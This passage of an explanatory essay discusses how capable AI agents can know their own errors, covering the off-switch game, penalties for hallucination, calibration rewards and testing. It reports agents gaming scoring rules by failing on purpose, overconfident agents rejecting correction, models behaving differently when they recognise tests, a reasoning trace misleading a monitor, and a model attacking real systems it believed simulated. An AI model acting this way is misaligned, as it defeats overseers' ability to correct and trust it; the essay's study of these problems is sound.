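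Suppose a robot uses one bit of its two-bit memory to record whether a lamp is on. If the bit is set to "on", the lamp may be on, or it may be off and the record wrong. The memory is the same in both cases. A larger memory doesn't remove the problem, since each of its states can still occur with the lamp on or off. If the robot checks the lamp again, the new reading goes into the same memory and could be wrong too.

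The theorem therefore implies that no agent can rule out every possible error from the inside. It doesn't imply that errors are common, because it concerns which states are possible, not how probable they are. If the robot's sensor fails once in a million readings, the robot should be almost certain that the lamp is on. The theorem also doesn't make any particular fact about the room unknowable to the robot. The robot can still estimate its own error rate, which is a single number and far less than a complete description. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts the theorem for both classical and quantum measurement, but disputes a further conclusion that Breuer drew about quantum mechanics.

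The physicist David Wolpert has proved related limits on prediction. The basic obstacle is a question such as "Will you answer no to this question?", which a machine that has to say yes or no will always get wrong. Similarly, if one machine has to give the same answer as a second, and the second has to give the opposite answer to the first, one of them must fail. These results show that no machine can answer every question correctly, but not that a capable machine will often be wrong about anything people need to know.

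### When to accept correction

Confidence also affects whether an agent will let others correct it. Suppose that an action is worth +10 if it is good and −50 if it is bad, and that an agent is 90% sure it is good. This credence should already include the chance that the agent's reasoning is flawed. If the agent acts at once, it can expect

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

It could instead submit the plan to a corrector, who either approves or blocks it and makes the right choice with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking is worth 0. The agent can then expect

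0.9 × 10 × r − 0.1 × 50 × (1 − r) = 14r − 5.

This is more than 4 if r is above 9/14, or about 64%. An agent that is 99% sure can expect 9.4 from acting and 10.4r − 0.5 from submitting the plan, so submitting is better only if the corrector is right more than about 95% of the time.

| Confidence that the action is good | Without a corrector, the agent should | Reliability the corrector needs |
|---|---|---|
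| 50% | Do nothing | 83% |
| 83% | Do either | 50% |
| 90% | Act | 64% |
| 99% | Act | 95% |
| 99.9% | Act | 99.5% |

Now suppose that the agent is 99% sure that each such action is good, but only 90% of them are, and that the corrector is right 80% of the time. Over 1,000 actions, the agent alone would gain 9,000 points from good actions and lose 5,000 from bad ones, for a total of 4,000. With the corrector, it would carry out 720 good actions and 20 bad ones, for a total of 6,200. But because the agent is overconfident, it expects to score 9,400 alone and 7,820 with the corrector, so it rejects help that would raise its score.

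A corrector is useful only if they recognise the bad actions that the agent thinks are good. A corrector who approved everything would be right 90% of the time but would prevent none of the harm.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice for a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, possibly disabling the switch; announce its plan and let the human decide; or switch itself off.

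If the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that an agent can't expect to lose by using free information. Write U for the value of the action to the human. The expected advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0),

where E stands for the average. In the example above, a robot that is 90% sure gains the smaller of 9 and 5 by waiting, which is 5. At 99% it gains only 0.5, and at 100% it gains nothing. A robot that is certain of what the human wants should wait only if the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

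They also consider a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she allows 73% of actions worth +10 and fewer than 1% of those worth −50. A robot that is 90% sure its action is worth +10 rather than −50 should still wait for her, since it can expect 6.5 points if it waits and 4 if it acts immediately, but a robot that is 99% sure should act immediately, since waiting lowers its expected score from 9.4 to 7.2.

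According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers too much to be useful. Learning upsets this balance, because a robot that keeps observing people becomes more certain of what they want and has less and less reason to defer. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

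If the robot's confidence is justified, this does no harm by the standard of the game. A robot that is right 99% of the time scores better alone than with a corrector who is right 80% of the time. The danger is that a robot may become certain while it is still wrong. If its prior rules out what people want, it will treat their attempts to stop it as mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a reason for deference that remains as a robot learns people's preferences. Even if the robot knows exactly what a person wants, that person may know a fact that makes its plan disastrous. An agent that keeps doubting its facts and reasoning therefore has a lasting reason to listen, and this reason is stronger when the stakes are high. If a bad action lost 1,000 points instead of 50, an agent that was 99% sure its action was good would still expect to lose slightly by acting. It should then accept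 correction from anyone who was right a little more than half the time.

But people may also become less reliable at correcting an agent when it moves on to problems they can't follow. If they do no better than chance at recognising its bad plans, even a perfectly calibrated agent gains nothing by waiting for their approval. A designer who still wants people to be able to stop such an agent can't rely on its uncertainty alone.

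## How could a very capable agent be trained and tested to know its own errors?

An overconfident agent will reject correction it needs, so it matters what training teaches it about its own mistakes. Ordinary training and testing often teach it to guess.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Someone with only a 5% chance of being right still does better by answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep inventing facts partly because developers compare them using tests like this. A model that guesses when unsure gets a higher score than one that knows the same things but admits when it is unsure.

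*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini wins on accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that one may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing invented facts.

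The usual remedy is to take away points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0, an agent with a probability p of being right can expect

p − L × (1 − p)

from answering. This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, the penalty therefore has to be

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. An agent that is 95% sure can expect to gain 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points by answering, while one that is 80% sure can expect to lose a point.

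An agent can't respond to a penalty it doesn't know about, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in each question. This reversed the ranking of the two OpenAI models. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It had scored lower on the ordinary test because it was cautious, not because it knew less.

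Kalai and colleagues then gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under stricter rules. As the rules became stricter, the models nearly always declined more questions, but still too few. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Better grading wouldn't remove every cause of invented facts, because one cause is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many similar facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The theorem applies to models that are calibrated in a special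 sense, which is roughly that the texts to which a model assigns high probability appear in its output about as often as in the data. Such a model can still state a false birthday without expressing any doubt, so later training has to teach it how likely its own claims are to be true.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A penalty of 9 points can teach an agent to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, but that is not much help to a user who needs 99%. If the agent states a probability instead, each user can apply their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward accurate probabilities during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Write y = 1 if the answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong, and q for the confidence the model states. The reward is

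y − (q − y)².

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with full confidence earns 1 point, a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Because the Brier score is proper, an agent whose answer has a probability p of being right does best by stating q = p. Its expected score is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the agent also gains by finding answers more likely to be right.

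Some other proper scores would reward an agent for giving wrong answers on purpose. The logarithmic score penalizes an agent by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this penalty has no upper limit. An agent that is 30% sure of its best answer can expect 0.3 points for correctness and an average penalty of 0.61, for a total of −0.31. It can instead score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

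Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a simple prediction task. A model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it was almost perfectly calibrated but never right. A model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The penalty's weight matters as well as its upper limit. If the Brier term counted double, an honest agent's expected reward would be p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 50%, so deliberate failure would again score higher.

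A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) therefore has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and uses both in training.

### Agents that learn to predict failure

An agent that works in many steps needs to know whether the whole task will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its own chance of completing the task. It attempted each training task six times, and the reward compared every estimate with the outcome of that attempt. The last column of the table covers four versions of this reward.

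| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |
| Average confidence, all steps | 48% | 8–16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate of the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

Hathidara acknowledges that much of the gain in calibration came from learning the base rate of success. Successful attempts were much shorter than failed ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. An agent that predicted a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents' scores. The last two rows are better evidence that the agent learned to tell successes from failures.

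The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, training had produced no clear improvement. In a second simulated environment, the trained agent got better at telling its good attempts from its bad ones during the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full attempt. Such an agent could hand difficult tasks to a person before it starts, but it would be much less useful for warning that a task it can usually do is going wrong. Each version of the training also ran only once, on a model far less capable than the leading ones.

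### Correcting confidence after training

A developer can also correct an agent's confidence without changing the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fitted a simple formula to records of finished tasks. The formula uses 48 features of a record, such as how the probabilities of the agent's words changed from step to step, to estimate how likely the agent is to have succeeded.

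| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, corrected | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level, many fields) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the correction removed almost all the calibration error, but it was hardly better than the agent at telling which of the agent's answers were right. It had mainly learned how often the agent fails on such questions.

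A correction of this kind stops working when conditions change, just as the doctor's record stopped being a good guide when a new schedule left her exhausted more often. If users start bringing an agent harder tasks, it will be right less often than its record suggests. If it still states the same confidence as before, the correction will leave it overconfident, with no sign that anything has changed. A new tool or another round of training can have the same effect. Calibration learned in training can also fail when conditions change. Hathidara's agents learned low confidence in an environment where they usually failed, and they might well be underconfident in an easier one.

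Zhang and colleagues report that their correction often carries over to new kinds of task. They trained one version on several sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of planning and tool-use tasks it hadn't seen. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. Some features of a record may therefore be signs of trouble across different kinds of task. But they could tell that the correction still worked because GAIA has known answers.

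### When the checkers know less than the agent

Suppose an agent works on problems that are too hard for its checkers. It is right 60% of the time, and the checkers accept every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so they accept 80% of its answers. A proper scoring rule applied to these verdicts rewards the agent for predicting them accurately, so the agent will learn to report 80% confidence rather than 60%. If the agent knows that an answer is wrong but expects the checkers to accept it, the agent will score higher by claiming to be sure the answer is right.

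Weaker versions of this problem already exist. Kalai and colleagues note that the language models that grade many tests sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge success, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. If an agent has an ECE of 0.03 measured against such a judge, its ECE measured against the truth could be noticeably larger.

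Checkers who don't know the answers can ask the agent questions that events will settle later, such as how an experiment will turn out. They only have to record the agent's probabilities and wait. They can also ask about open conjectures if a program can check the proofs. Khaitan and colleagues measured a model's overconfidence about research mathematics this way.

Such tests are slow, and by the rule of three, supporting a claim of high reliability may take thousands of predictions with known outcomes. The questions that get settled may also differ from the ones that matter most. An agent could be well calibrated about experiments that finish within a year but badly overconfident about whether a bridge design will last a century. An agent that can influence events can also improve its score by making its own predictions come true.

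Testers can get answers sooner by planting faults. They might freeze a sensor, make a search tool return last month's data, or change a number in the agent's notes. They know what is wrong because they caused it, even if the agent is far better than they are at the task. They also need runs without faults, because an agent that suspected everything would catch every planted fault.

Tests with planted faults can overstate how often the agent's alarms will be correct in real use, because real faults are much rarer than planted ones. Suppose the agent raises the alarm in 80% of runs with a fault and 5% of runs without one. If testers plant faults in half the runs, 94% of its alarms will be correct, but if real faults occur in one run in 1,000, fewer than 2% of its alarms in real use will be correct.

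Testers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones the agent misses. If the agent finds 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones, so it missed about ten. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. But testers can plant only faults they can think of, and a very capable agent may find those easily while overlooking subtler ones. The true number missed would then be higher than ten.

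Consistency checks don't require knowing the right answer. Kalai and colleagues had each of their four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model said "I don't know". The percentages below are calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
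|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Its main weakness is that a model can make the same mistake twice. More than a third of the answers that Claude gave consistently were wrong, as the last column shows. If training rewarded consistency directly, an agent could learn to repeat its mistakes more reliably.

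Independent reviewers may catch a mistake that the agent always makes. They don't need to be able to do the agent's work, because finding a gap in a proof or rerunning an experiment is often easier than devising the proof or experiment. But reviewers who learned from similar data may share the agent's errors, just as all three coding models were overoptimistic.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer, as it seems to have misled the monitor that watched Claude Mythos 5. At least one reviewer should therefore probably judge the results before reading the agent's explanation. Developers should also keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training, because an agent trained on a reviewer's verdicts may learn to satisfy that reviewer without making fewer mistakes.

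To find out how much ordinary reviewers miss, a developer could choose 100 answers at random and pay experts to spend weeks on each. Random selection matters because an agent or reviewer who picked the cases might leave out the worst ones. This method would still reveal only errors that experts can recognise given enough time.

### Agents that recognise tests

These tests are informative only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose an agent admits its doubts 98% of the time when it thinks it is being tested, and 70% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it admit its doubts 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95% of the time, but users will see it do so 70% of the time. The agent may have learned different habits in training environments and in ordinary conversations, without trying to deceive anyone.

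An agent may also be less careful when it believes it is being tested. This happened in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, when models mistook real systems for parts of an exercise. Planted faults could make this worse. An agent that has learned that strange readings usually come from testers may dismiss a real fault as planted, unless its training penalises it as much for ignoring faults it believes are fake as for ignoring ones it believes are real.

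Testers could ask the agent to estimate the chance that it is being tested, but the question may make it suspicious. A better method is to put harmless faults into ordinary work, as some airports do when they add pictures of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Testers can also replay records of real work and change only what the agent believes about its situation. When Anthropic did this with its internal research model, whether the model stopped depended on whether it believed the situation was real. If a model's behaviour depends on that belief, testers can't use results from a test it recognises to predict what it will do elsewhere.

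Replays cover only situations that have already occurred, and a more capable agent may learn to recognise when it is in a replay. Finding no gap between the two versions is weaker evidence than finding one, because the agent may have recognised both as tests.

### What developers ask of their systems

Developers also describe in writing how their models should handle uncertainty, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it fits any penalty for wrong answers above zero. A penalty of 0.1 points per error would make answering worthwhile above 9% confidence, while a penalty of 9 points would make it worthwhile only above 90%. No single penalty would suit every case, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does much less harm than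 inventing the weight limit of a lift.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence. It also gives reasons for a model to be more cautious than a human professional. A model often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation, and it may be unable to stop and consult a colleague. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so they are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. On long autonomous tasks, the constitution asks a model to be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. This is close to the expected-value argument for holding back at 95% confidence. Within months, Mythos 5 nevertheless attacked real systems after persuading itself that they were simulated, so writing the norm down was not enough to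 make the model follow it.
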